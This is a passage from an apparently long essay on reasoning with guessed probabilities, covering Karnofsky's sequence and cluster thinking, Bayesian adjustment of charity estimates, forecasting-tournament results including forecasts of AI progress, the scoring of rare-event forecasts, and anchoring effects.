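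Sequence thinking is more transparent than cluster thinking, because a sequence thinker can write down each step and a critic can then attack a particular one. A cluster thinker may only be able to say that similar plans tend to go badly, because the experience behind that judgment is hard to put into words. Karnofsky thinks GiveWell's cost-effectiveness calculations have probably helped more by making its staff clarify and debate their views than by ranking charities.

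Sequence thinkers can also come to understand a subject more deeply. Karnofsky says they often begin with naive questions and poor judgments, while cluster thinkers have reasonable opinions from the start but improve less with study. Someone who understands the causes can predict what will happen in unfamiliar conditions, where past patterns don't help.

The style also produces original ideas, because it lets people set aside expert opinion and see where an argument leads. Karnofsky at first resisted several ideas he now considers extremely important, including the advantage of giving to poor countries and some warnings about global catastrophes. They had looked to him like naive chains of logic, but he later learned that people had investigated them more thoroughly than he had realized.

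Using one unit for everything also helps with scope insensitivity, the failure to care more about 200,000 birds than about 2,000. But Karnofsky isn't sure that sequence thinking is less biased overall. Somebody still has to guess the value of colonizing space, and they can often reach whatever conclusion they want by choosing the guess.

Holden Karnofsky handles promising but doubtful ideas by making limited bets on them. When he helped start GiveWell, he believed many of the ideas behind it were probably wrong, but he expected the organization to test and improve them. Its early figures for the cost of saving a life turned out to be too optimistic.

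### Estimates that are too good to be true

Karnofsky had defended a similar view with mathematics in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). His first example is that a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars is probably better than one with three reviews averaging 5. The website BeerAdvocate dealt with small numbers of reviews by adding ten imaginary ones to each beer, all at the site's average of 3.66. A beer with three five-star reviews gets (3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66) / 13, or about 3.97, and one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 gets 4.70.

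Charity estimates don't come with a number of reviews, so Karnofsky uses the size of the likely error instead. The donor starts with a prior, which is the range of values she would expect from a donation before seeing the estimate. Suppose the prior and the error in the estimate both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The prior has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the estimate is x with an error of standard deviation s. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, worked out what the donor should then expect:

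adjusted value = (μ/σ² + x/s²) / (1/σ² + 1/s²)

Statisticians call 1/σ² and 1/s² precisions, so this is an average weighted by precision. Say the donor's prior is 1 ± 1, in whatever unit she likes, where the figure after ± is the standard deviation. Someone then gives her an estimate of 10 ± 2. Its precision is a quarter of the prior's, and the adjusted value is

(1 × 1 + 10 × ¼) / (1 + ¼) = 2.8.

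If the estimate is 1,000 ± 1,000, its precision is one millionth, and the adjusted value is 1.001. The donor should give this estimate almost no weight and prefer the charity with the estimate of 10.

Karnofsky applies this adjustment to Pascal's mugging, where someone promises an enormous benefit with almost no evidence. With a prior of 0 ± 1 and an estimate of X ± X, the adjusted value is X/(X² + 1). Once X is above 1, the adjusted value falls as the promise grows, and for a promise of a million it is about one millionth.

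Many people would instead assign a 99.99% chance that the promise is worthless and a 0.01% chance that it is true, which still makes it worth 100. Karnofsky thinks this sounds cautious but isn't nearly cautious enough. He made the same complaint about Ord's paper on collider safety, which allows for a 90% chance that its own argument is flawed. Ord replied in the comments that he also adjusts estimates toward a prior, but that a normal distribution is the wrong shape for the mugger and collider cases.

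### How rare are extreme values?

Ord's objection matters because a normal distribution makes extreme values almost impossible. Kaas (2013), in *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, calculates that a value ten standard deviations above the mean is about 10²² times less likely than the mean. With such a prior, even excellent evidence can't show a donor that she has found something extraordinary. If her estimate is 1,000 ± 10, the formula gives 10.9, which is ten of the prior's standard deviations above its mean and 99 of the estimate's standard deviations below the estimate.

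Statisticians know this problem well. Gagnon (2021) explains in *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression* that when a normal prior conflicts with normally distributed data, the result is a compromise that fits neither. The usual remedy is a prior with heavier tails, which gives extreme values a low probability but not a negligible one. As the conflict grows, the result then depends more on the data and less on the prior.

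We can see the effect with an invented prior. Suppose 999 in 1,000 donations have values of 1 ± 1, as before, but the rest have values of 1 ± 1,000.

| Estimate | Adjusted value, normal prior | Adjusted value, heavier tails |
|---|---|---|
| 10 ± 1 | 5.5 | 10.0 |
| 10 ± 2 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| 10 ± 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 ± 10 | 10.9 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 ± 1,000 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

The donor can now accept precise estimates almost at face value while still discounting the shaky estimate of 1,000 very heavily. But the size of that discount depends on how common the unusual group is. If it made up one donation in 100, the estimate of 1,000 ± 1,000 would become 5.5 and 10 ± 2 would become only 3.3, so the shaky estimate would rank higher. Few donors could say whether such donations are one in 100 or one in 1,000.

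Some real charities are far out in the tail. Kaas quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who points out that vaccination in poor countries appears to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical efforts in rich ones. A donor with a normal prior could have dismissed the first good evidence for this as a fluke.

Karnofsky replied that his conclusion didn't need a normal distribution, and that the crucial question was whether the probability of doing at least X amount of good falls faster than X rises. Kaas gives an example in which it does. One charity in 1,000 saves at least 1,000 lives per million dollars, and one in a million saves at least 100,000. Finding a charity in the second group is less hopeless than it sounds, because most of the million aren't attempting anything on that scale. People also overcome such odds when they recognize a familiar face in a foreign country. The prior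 odds may be billions to one, yet they soon become certain who it is.

But a rough calculation about AI research is much weaker evidence than a face. Kaas cites an estimate from a conference talk that such research saves eight lives per dollar, compared with about one life per $1,000 for international aid. On those figures, research would be the better choice unless the estimate had less than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. This low threshold assumes the estimate is either correct or worthless, and the figure of eight lives is also a guess. Kaas wrote the post with funding from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk.

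Kaas also warns donors not to adjust an estimate that its author has already lowered for seeming too good to be true.

### Combining several models

In *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, Karnofsky (2014) tries to express cluster thinking mathematically. He compares a bet that pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads with an investment that pays $100 if a business goes public. The investor knows little about the business and puts its chance of going public at 50%. Both have an expected value of $50, but the investor could easily be wrong about the business.

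That difference matters once the investor considers something else he knows, such as his poor record with investments. Karnofsky treats each perspective as a model with its own expected value and uncertainty, then takes the precision-weighted average. To use invented figures, suppose the investor's record suggests that anything he chooses will lose $20, give or take $30. The coin bet is worth $50 ± $1, so the average stays at about $50 and he should take it. If the business is worth $50 ± $60, the average is −$6 and he should stay out.

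Nick Beckstead, a former GiveWell employee, objected with another pair of models. In one, the value of an action is 1,000 ± 10, and in the other it is 10,000 ± 100. The formula gives 1,089, which both models practically rule out. Beckstead would have multiplied each value by the probability that its model is right and added the results. Karnofsky thought 1,089 was defensible because the first model was so much more certain. He also said that his models were different ways of looking at one question, so more than one could be useful. Owen Cotton-Barratt, another commenter, seems to have diagnosed the problem better. He said that if two confident models disagree that much, one of them is badly wrong, and someone should find out which.

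Karnofsky's page uses a worked example with very heavy tails to show that the result doesn't depend on thin ones. But he reported medians, and an expected value is a mean. Cotton-Barratt thought this was misleading, because a rare, enormous outcome barely affects the median but can dominate the mean. When Karnofsky published the means, one model with a median of about 22,500 had a mean of about 156 billion. He maintained that making a model wildly more optimistic and more uncertain still had little effect once he combined it with the others. That supports his argument for the distributions and combining method he chose, but it doesn't establish a general limit on what an uncertain argument can be worth.

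### Many weak arguments

Karnofsky says his view overlaps with an idea from Jonah Sinick, another former GiveWell employee, who contrasted relying on many weak arguments with relying on one relatively strong one. The formula shows why many weak arguments can be better. With the prior of 1 ± 1, one estimate of 10 ± 2 gave an adjusted value of 2.8. Four independent estimates of 10 ± 2 average to 10 ± 1, which gives an adjusted value of 5.5. The four estimates are more convincing together because their errors tend to cancel out.

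They have to be independent, though. If all four people copied the same mistaken figure, the adjusted value should stay at 2.8. In the story of the two charities, expert opinion and the track record both favor vaccination. If the experts prefer vaccination because of its track record, the cluster thinker has counted some of her evidence twice. A long list of reasons can therefore make her too confident, just as Hanson's long list of conditions can make a sequence thinker too confident.

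In the comments on the 2011 GiveWell post, Sinick argued that charities plausibly differ in value by many orders of magnitude, and that people relying on intuition often miss these differences. He thought choosing a charity from the highest order of magnitude therefore mattered more than anything else, and he saw no way to do that without explicit numbers.

### Can anyone check the weights?

A sequence thinker's guesses are at least visible. When a cluster thinker says she has weighed everything and prefers vaccination, nobody else can tell how much each consideration counted. Helen Toner pointed out in the comments on the 2014 GiveWell post that cluster thinking looks a lot like rationalization, where someone who loses one argument produces another. Karnofsky conceded that he often mistakes cluster thinking for rationalization, and rationalization for cluster thinking. Beckstead worried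 about rationalizing in this way himself, and suggested that anyone who loses one of ten arguments should reexamine the other nine.

Writing down a formula doesn't remove the problem. BeerAdvocate gave no reason for adding ten imaginary reviews instead of one or 100, and Karnofsky believed the site had once used a larger number. When it changed the number, little-known beers overtook the popular ones that had dominated its list.

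A reader of the 2011 post proposed a partial remedy from the psychologist Robyn Dawes. When a decision involves several criteria that are hard to compare, simple formulas with roughly chosen weights often predict outcomes better than experts do, because a formula treats every case the same way. A donor could choose her weights before looking at any charity, and other people could then check whether she had kept to them. They still couldn't check whether the weights were right without a record of how much good past donations did.

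Cluster thinking also favors convention, as Karnofsky intends. He counts "what seems normal is good" as one of the perspectives, and accepts that this can encourage people to conform to terrible beliefs. A milder drawback is that he has himself been slow to accept good ideas. He relies on the limited bets to protect against this, but they work only if somebody is willing to fund ideas that seem probably wrong under cluster thinking.

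Limiting the weight of uncertain arguments can also make a decision insensitive to facts. Wiblin imagines a donor who believes nothing exists beyond the solar system. She gives a space colonization charity full marks for potential, but still prefers another charity. Scientists then discover that the universe is 10²² times larger. The space charity already had full marks, so her decision doesn't change. Karnofsky didn't think this reaction was necessarily wrong. It is reasonable if her main doubt was whether the charity could achieve anything, but much harder to defend if she doubted that space was big enough to matter.

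Beckstead raised a case where the uncertain argument clearly ought to win, in which an action would be weird, rude and against company policy but could conceivably prevent a nuclear meltdown. Karnofsky answered that certainty limits an argument's weight but isn't the only thing that determines it. In his view, an extremely uncertain argument can matter only a little, a moderately certain one a lot, and a highly certain one overwhelmingly. This is sensible, but the donor still has to judge how certain an argument is, and most of the disagreement about AI risk is over that judgment.

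### Sequence thinking with better priors

Ord thought Karnofsky had conflated the question of whether to choose the option with the highest expected value with the question of how to calculate that value. If a raw estimate ignores the prior, the donor should correct it and still maximize expected value, so on this view cluster thinking is sequence thinking with better priors.

Karnofsky accepts much of this in principle, and regards both styles as approximations to an ideal way of reasoning that nobody can carry out. But he disagrees about practice, because he thinks he has absorbed a lot of information about what tends to work, and that a prior based only on what he could name and justify would often be less accurate than his intuition. Amodei agreed, and compared explicit expected value calculations to explaining the Second World War by simulating every particle on Earth.

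GiveWell's later practice mixes the two approaches. Critics had warned it about the optimizer's curse, the tendency for the highest of many uncertain estimates to be an overestimate. Adam Salisbury, a GiveWell researcher, replied that it mostly deals with this by skeptically adjusting the key inputs to its calculations. He admitted that it hadn't always done so, and said it planned to be more consistent and to run sensitivity checks more routinely. These steps refine sequence thinking. *Why GiveWell should use complete uncertainty quantification* goes further and applies a formal prior to GiveWell's recommended charities. With a low prior, New Incentives, one of those charities, might deserve less money. The post notes that this result is rough because the right prior probably isn't normal.

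The distinction has also come up in arguments about AI policy. At an effective altruism conference, one participant kept meeting people who dismissed a particular policy or technical success on the grounds that it wouldn't matter without another, harder one. The participant thought they were relying too much on sequence thinking, and could imagine the harder effort failing completely while the easier success still mattered a great deal.

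An invented example shows how large the mistake could be. Suppose a rule that makes AI companies report dangerous incidents would prevent a disaster if countries also signed a treaty, and the treaty has a 10% chance of being signed. Someone who considers only that possibility gives the rule a 10% chance of preventing the disaster. But without a treaty, there is still a 20% chance that a report alerts one government in time to prevent the disaster. The total is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 28%. The 10% estimate was too low because it missed a second way to succeed, whereas Hanson's calculation would be too high if he had missed a condition.

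Another participant objected that a sequence thinker can add the second route to the model. The reply was that sequence thinkers tend to use models with too few routes, but nobody offered evidence that they make this mistake more often than other people. The objection is right about this example, because anyone who can describe the second route can also include it in the calculation, without needing the limit on uncertain arguments. The limit could help only with routes that nobody has thought of, and the donor has to guess whether those are more likely to help or to hurt.

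## How accurate guessed probabilities have been

Defenders and critics of guessed probabilities both make claims that a track record could test. A large record exists for one kind of question, namely whether an event in world politics will happen within months.

### The geopolitical tournaments

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, began a four-year series of forecasting tournaments, described in *Developing expert political judgment* (2016). In the first two, five university teams competed to submit the most accurate daily probabilities on political and economic questions. These included whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date and whether China's economy would grow faster than a certain rate that quarter. IARPA made no effort to pick questions that suited statistical models,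 so most of the answers were guessed probabilities.

Tetlock and his fellow psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers. The team pooled their forecasts, gave more weight to people with good records, and then moved the result further from 50%. This last step makes sense because a plain average is too cautious when each volunteer knows only part of the evidence and hedges accordingly.

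*Research summary prediction polling* reports that the project's best method was on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of its daily forecasts across 200 questions. A person can often pick the right side by assuming that nothing will change, so this is a weaker test than calibration. *Confidence Calibration in a Multi-year Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* reports that forecasters' confidence roughly matched their accuracy over three years. They were about 3% overconfident, mainly when they were most sure of themselves.

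Mellers, Ungar and colleagues found in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* that forecasters became more accurate when they had about an hour of training in probability, when they worked in teams, and when the best performers were grouped together. Each year, the top 2% of the tournament's forecasters were named "superforecasters". Among thousands of forecasters, some would finish near the top by luck and should then fall back the following year, but the superforecasters generally stayed ahead. So on questions like the tournament's, one person's guess about a unique event can be reliably better than another's.

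### What rounding costs

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately estimated that a group of Cuban exiles had about a 30% chance of toppling Fidel Castro. In their written report to President Kennedy, they said only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The report's author expected people to read this as "not too good", but Kennedy took it to mean the odds were favorable.

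*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), by Friedman, Baker, Mellers, Tetlock and the economist Richard Zeckhauser, describes why many intelligence analysts prefer phrases to numbers. They think numbers would make their judgments look more rigorous than they are. One textbook raises the question of what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance, apart from greater conviction. If nothing else does, rounding forecasts should do no harm, and it might help by making overconfident people's forecasts less extreme.

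To find out, the researchers took 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people in the Good Judgment Project made on 380 yes-or-no questions. They divided the scale from 0 to 100% into equal categories, rounded every forecast to the midpoint of its category, and calculated how much worse the Brier score became. With three categories, for example, everything above 67% becomes 83.3%. Two categories correspond to phrases such as "we judge that", three to low, medium and high confidence, and seven to a typical official list of phrases such as "very unlikely". Forecasts on the same question tend to be right or wrong together, so the researchers treated each question as one observation.

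The table gives the average increase in the Brier score, where a higher score is worse.

| Forecasters | Original Brier score | Seven categories | Three categories | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15% |
| Trained, working in teams | 0.136 | 3.3% | 18% | 49% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 40% | 236% | 562% |
| Everyone | 0.153 | 1.9% | 12% | 31% |

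Even untrained people working alone scored better than 0.25, the score for always saying 50%. Their scores got worse when the researchers rounded their forecasts, and rounding hurt the best forecasters' scores the most. Mellers told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that concerns about false precision "can be real", but that in geopolitical forecasting, coarse scales throw away the beliefs of the most accurate and thoughtful people.

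The 562% figure overstates the effect of rounding on a typical question, where two categories increased the superforecasters' error by 142% and seven categories by 10%. With only two categories, every forecast becomes 25% or 75%, so the error on any question is at least 0.0625. Before rounding, the superforecasters' error was below 0.032 on half of the questions, often because they were almost sure of the answer and right.

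Better categories remove most of the loss in accuracy. In 2015 the US Director of National Intelligence recommended seven phrases whose ranges are narrower near 0 and 100%, so that "remote" covers only 1% to 5%. Rounding to those ranges made accuracy scores 0.7% worse on average across all forecasters and 6.1% worse for superforecasters. A reader who knew the range behind each phrase would therefore lose little by reading phrases instead of numbers. Kennedy had no such list, and hearing 30% as better than even is a much larger mistake than rounding to seven equal categories, which moves a forecast by about seven points at most.

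Friedman and colleagues also looked for the smallest number of categories into which each person's forecasts could be rounded without a statistically detectable loss of accuracy. The average superforecaster needed 11.3, each about nine percentage points wide. They estimated from a regression that a typical participant who never became a superforecaster needed only about four. Finer distinctions were associated with training, teamwork and practice, but not much with education, numeracy or cognitive style.

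These numbers are lower limits, because a small loss is hard to detect in one person's forecasts. But they aren't enough to confirm Alexander's claim on Astral Codex Ten that when superforecasters say 23%, the event happens closer to 23% of the time than 20%. Most people in the tournament didn't try to be that exact, and about three-quarters of all forecasts were multiples of five.

A whole percentage is probably more exact than most individuals can justify, but on most forecasts the extra detail did no harm. The exception was forecasts below 14% or above 86%. When the researchers rounded these to about 7% or 93%, ordinary participants' scores got slightly worse on average but slightly better on the typical question. Superforecasters' scores got much worse by both measures. Most estimates of the probability of extinction are below 14%, where fine distinctions helped reliably only when superforecasters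 made them.

The results also come from short-term questions with clear answers. On average, people made their forecasts 76 days before the question closed, and IARPA required questions precise enough for judges to record the outcome. Rounding reduced accuracy by a similar amount at all the time spans in the data, but none of the forecasts were about events several years away.

### The 2022 tournament

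In 2022, Tetlock and the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose questions were closer to the ones people argue about. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some of the 172 questions would be settled within a few years, while others were about human extinction by 2100. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction by then at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The organizers hoped to learn whether people who do well on short-term questions give higher or lower estimates on the long-term ones.

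By 2025, 38 of the short questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarizes the results. Participants badly underestimated progress in AI. The table shows the average probability they had given to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
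| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

A good forecaster will sometimes give a 9% probability to things that happen. Four such results in the same direction look bad, but they aren't independent mistakes, because someone who expects AI to improve slowly will be wrong about all of them. Participants were not pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did, and the median superforecaster expected machines to capture 32 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as they did.

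Across the 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants were no more accurate than two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but still no better than extending the trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

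The institute then compared each person's accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk and found correlations close to zero. The most accurate quarter of participants were about as worried as the others. This is disappointing for anyone who hoped, as Linch did in his exchange with Chugg, that other forecasts would show whose extinction estimate to trust. But it is weak evidence that no link exists, because the participants differed little in accuracy and 38 questions are few for ranking people who are nearly equal.

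Giving the AI questions more weight would favor the experts and their higher estimate of extinction, because the experts gave more than twice as much probability to what happened on those questions. But the questions were about how fast AI would improve, and someone can predict that well and still be wrong about whether a very capable AI would kill anyone.

### Newer forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters had made the same mistake before and have made it since. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment, run by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt from 2021 to 2023, in which AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH. By the second year the AI experts were better calibrated, but the superforecasters' predictions were still too low. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting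 system, notes that skill in one domain doesn't necessarily carry over to others.

The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compares forecasts from the panel and elsewhere with what happened. Todd had argued in 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and he joined the panel that August. He forecast that the best AI would score 23% on a programming test called LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026, well above the average forecast in any of the panel's groups. The best AI scored 53% by the end of 2025. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

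The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026. Todd had given only a 7% chance that AI would solve one by December 2027.

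Todd blames his error partly on assuming that a recent speed-up might not last, and partly on misinterpreting test scores. Progress tends to be steady on a logarithmic scale, where going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a forecast that adds two points each year will soon be far too low. Todd thinks he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and that his forecasts improved afterwards.

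Other forecasts were too high or about right. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by forecasters and former AI company staff, predicted extremely fast progress. Two of its authors, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the measurable quantities were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised that estimate to about 75%. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and economic output so far.

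Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He calculates that the research tasks AI can complete with 80% reliability are less than a hundredth as long as the *AI 2027* scenario implies. If he is right, people have been too pessimistic about test scores, while some of them were too optimistic about practical work. A forecaster who responded to the benchmark record by expecting faster progress everywhere would then be even more over-optimistic about practical work.

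### Forecasts made by AI

On ordinary questions, AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. ForecastBench combines questions that a program generates from data series with questions from prediction markets. A system from the company Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median on the market questions, but the margin was small enough to be due to chance.

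This comparison has two weaknesses. The superforecasters last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would do on later questions. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, criticizes the comparison for this reason. Forecasters also see the market price when they answer a market question, and anyone who copies it will score well. *The Copier Line* (Dominus 2026) tested the 527 people and systems on the leaderboard and found none that had reliably beaten the price.

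A live contest on the forecasting site Metaculus does not rely on a frozen snapshot. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to rule out luck. The four best individual forecasters were still human. A year earlier, in the second quarter of 2025, the gap between the teams was about 20 points.

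The more important question for the dispute over guessed probabilities is whether these systems are good at anything besides short, ordinary questions. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, lists what remains unproven. About a year earlier, the institute had found that AI systems were much worse at conditional questions, such as how one party's election win would change the chance of a stock market crash. Policy decisions depend on such questions, which are hard to score because only one of the two futures happens. Karnofsky's example of a bill and unemployment had the same problem. The institute's researchers are trying to get around it with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved game, change one thing, and replay it many times to see what difference the change makes.

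AI systems, like human forecasters, have underestimated AI progress. Alexander says that in the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year, months before OpenAI published a solution to one.

### Can anyone score a one-in-a-million forecast?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster could greatly exaggerate rare risks without it ever affecting their score noticeably. In their view, if one forecaster put the chance of extinction from AI at 1% and another put it at one in a million, we couldn't choose between the two even if both had long records.

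They support this with a thought experiment. The true probabilities of many events are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Forecaster F knows every true probability and reports it. Forecaster G also knows them but never reports less than 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. F is the better forecaster. How many forecasts would each have to make before F had a 95% chance of a better average score?

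Narayanan and Kapoor use the Brier score and the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. Higher log scores are better. If an event occurs, a forecast of 50% scores −0.7, a forecast of 1% scores −4.6, and a forecast of 0% scores negative infinity. Narayanan and Kapoor find that it would take about a hundred million forecasts with the log score and about a trillion with the Brier score.

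The numbers are huge because F's advantage is tiny compared with the noise in the scores. Let ε be G's floor of 0.01. The forecasters differ only on events whose true probability is below ε, which are 1% of the total. On those events F's average advantage is roughly ε with the log score and ε² with the Brier score, so over all events it is roughly ε² and ε³. Each score has a variance of about 0.1, so the average of N scores has a random error of about √(0.1/N). For this error to be smaller than F's advantage, N has to be around 1/ε⁴, or 10⁸, with the log score and 1/ε⁶, or 10¹², with the Brier score.

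This assumes that F and G forecast different sets of events. Nearly all the noise then comes from questions on which they would have given the same forecast. G may come out ahead only because he happened to get more predictable questions. If both answer the same questions, that luck cancels exactly. Narayanan and Kapoor don't work out the same-question case, so the calculation below is new.

Take only events whose true probability p is below ε, and write p as uε, where u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the event happens, F loses to G by ln(1/u), because F gave it a lower probability. If it doesn't happen, F wins by about ε − p. Weighting these by how often each occurs gives F's expected gain on a question:

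gain ≈ (ε − p) − p ln(1/u) = ε(1 − u + u ln u).

The average over all values of u is ε/4, or 0.0025. The variance of the difference between their scores comes almost entirely from the events that happen, so it is about

ε ∫u(ln u)² du = ε/4,

with the integral running from 0 to 1. For F to have a 95% chance of being ahead after N questions, the expected lead of Nε/4 has to be 1.645 times its standard deviation, √(Nε/4). Therefore

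N = 1.645² × 4/ε ≈ 1,100.

Only five or six of those 1,100 events would happen, so the bell curve behind the figure of 1.645 is a rough approximation. Allowing for that raises the number needed to about 1,400. If the contest mixed in questions of every probability, only one in a hundred would be useful, and the contest would need somewhat over 100,000 questions. With the Brier score, F's average gain is ε²/3 and the variance is ε³/3, so about a thousand rare events are again enough. The original design needed a trillion forecasts of all kinds.

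Counting how many of the events happen can expose a larger exaggeration even sooner. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events whose real chance is one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen. If 1% were right, the chance of none happening would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The same test could be applied to Karnofsky's "modesty probabilities", where people say 1% about things they find nearly impossible. Smaller probabilities need more events to test, and it would take about 30,000 to cast the same doubt on a probability of one in 10,000.

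So exaggeration of rare risks can be detected in principle, contrary to what Narayanan and Kapoor say, but detecting it is still hard in practice. The rounding study had only 380 questions from four years of tournaments, and most weren't about events that anyone would give a probability below 1%. The events also have to be independent. A thousand questions about whether one war will spread to various towns could all turn out the same way for the same reason. AI forecasters can answer thousands of questions cheaply, which would help, but people would still have to write good questions and wait for the outcomes.

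Even such a test would leave a larger problem for estimates of extinction. If it showed that events someone gives a 1% chance usually happen about one time in a thousand, a listener would have some reason to discount that person's 1% for AI, but the test couldn't show that AI is similar enough to the other events for the same correction to apply. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody should believe the announcement, because predicting elections well has little to do with knowing about aliens. Similarly, a person could be right about a thousand coups, epidemics and earthquakes and still have no idea how a machine more capable than people would behave.

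They also suspect that scoring encourages high estimates. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 2% or one in a million should report the average, about 1%, to get the best expected score. That is also the right figure for an expected value calculation. But a reader who sees only "1%" won't know that the forecaster sees an even chance that the risk is ten thousand times smaller.

Extinction forecasts can't be scored by waiting for the outcome, so researchers have tried reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. On questions such as the effects of COVID-19 policies, it produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring. The method assumes that people get closer to the truth when they think harder, and that they have no easier way to guess each other's answers. If forecasters share a bias, those who predict it score best. Narayanan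 and Kapoor add that the 2022 tournament's medians are now public, which gives participants in similar exercises an obvious number to start from.

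## What numbers do to the people who hear them

Critics of made-up numbers think a published figure pulls ordinary listeners' estimates toward it and makes a guess sound like a finding. Psychologists have tested both ideas, though rarely with numbers like p(doom).

### The pull of a number

Anchoring is people's tendency to shift their estimates toward a number they have already heard. The best-known demonstration is an experiment that Tversky and Kahneman described in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of people, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% in the group that saw a 10 and 45% in the group that saw a 65. A 55-point difference between two meaningless numbers had produced a 20-point difference between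 the estimates. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect. Rationalists know this experiment well because Yudkowsky retold it in the essay *Anchoring and Adjustment*.

Anchoring has replicated better than many other psychological effects. The Many Labs project repeated 13 experiments with 6,344 people in 36 samples, and *Investigating Variation in Replicability* reports that ten of the effects replicated consistently. The project took its anchoring questions from a 1995 study of 156 Berkeley students. The table shows the new results, as given in the LessWrong post *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias*. The last column shows the gap between the two groups' estimates divided by the gap between their anchors.

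| Quantity | Low anchor | High anchor | Mean estimate after low anchor | Mean estimate after high anchor | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babies born per day in the US | over 100 | under 50,000 | 3,200 | 26,700 | 47% |
| Population of Chicago | over 200,000 | under 5 million | 1.03 million | 3.00 million | 41% |
| Height of Mount Everest, feet | over 2,000 | under 45,500 | 11,800 | 34,500 | 52% |
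| San Francisco to New York, miles | over 1,500 | under 6,000 | 2,850 | 3,990 | 25% |

Part of the movement in participants' estimates was sensible. They learned that the true number was above the low anchor or below the high one, and someone who knew nothing about Mount Everest had reason to use that information.

The meta-analysis *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* covers 2,601 effect sizes and finds an average of 0.825 standard deviations. If estimates follow a bell curve, an effect of that size means the typical person who saw a high anchor guesses higher than about 80% of those who saw a low one. The average stays large after a correction for journals' preference for positive results, but the effect varies a great deal from study to study. It tends to shrink or vanish when the anchor is a random number or when accurate answers earn money. The wheel experiment used a random number and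 paid for accuracy, so its strong effect looks unusual.

Labeling a number as a guess may not stop it from influencing people. The people watching the wheel could see that its number meant nothing, yet their estimates moved toward it. The meta-analysis suggests that people usually discount such numbers more than they did. But an expert's guess isn't random, and a listener who thinks the expert knows something should move toward it. Suppose she would have put the risk from AI at 1%, hears a researcher say 10%, and settles on 4%. She has moved a third of the way, about as far as the wheel moved people. That is a mistake only if she would have moved nearly as far for a 10 on a wheel. An experiment could test this by giving the same 10% to two groups and telling only one of them that it came from a researcher.

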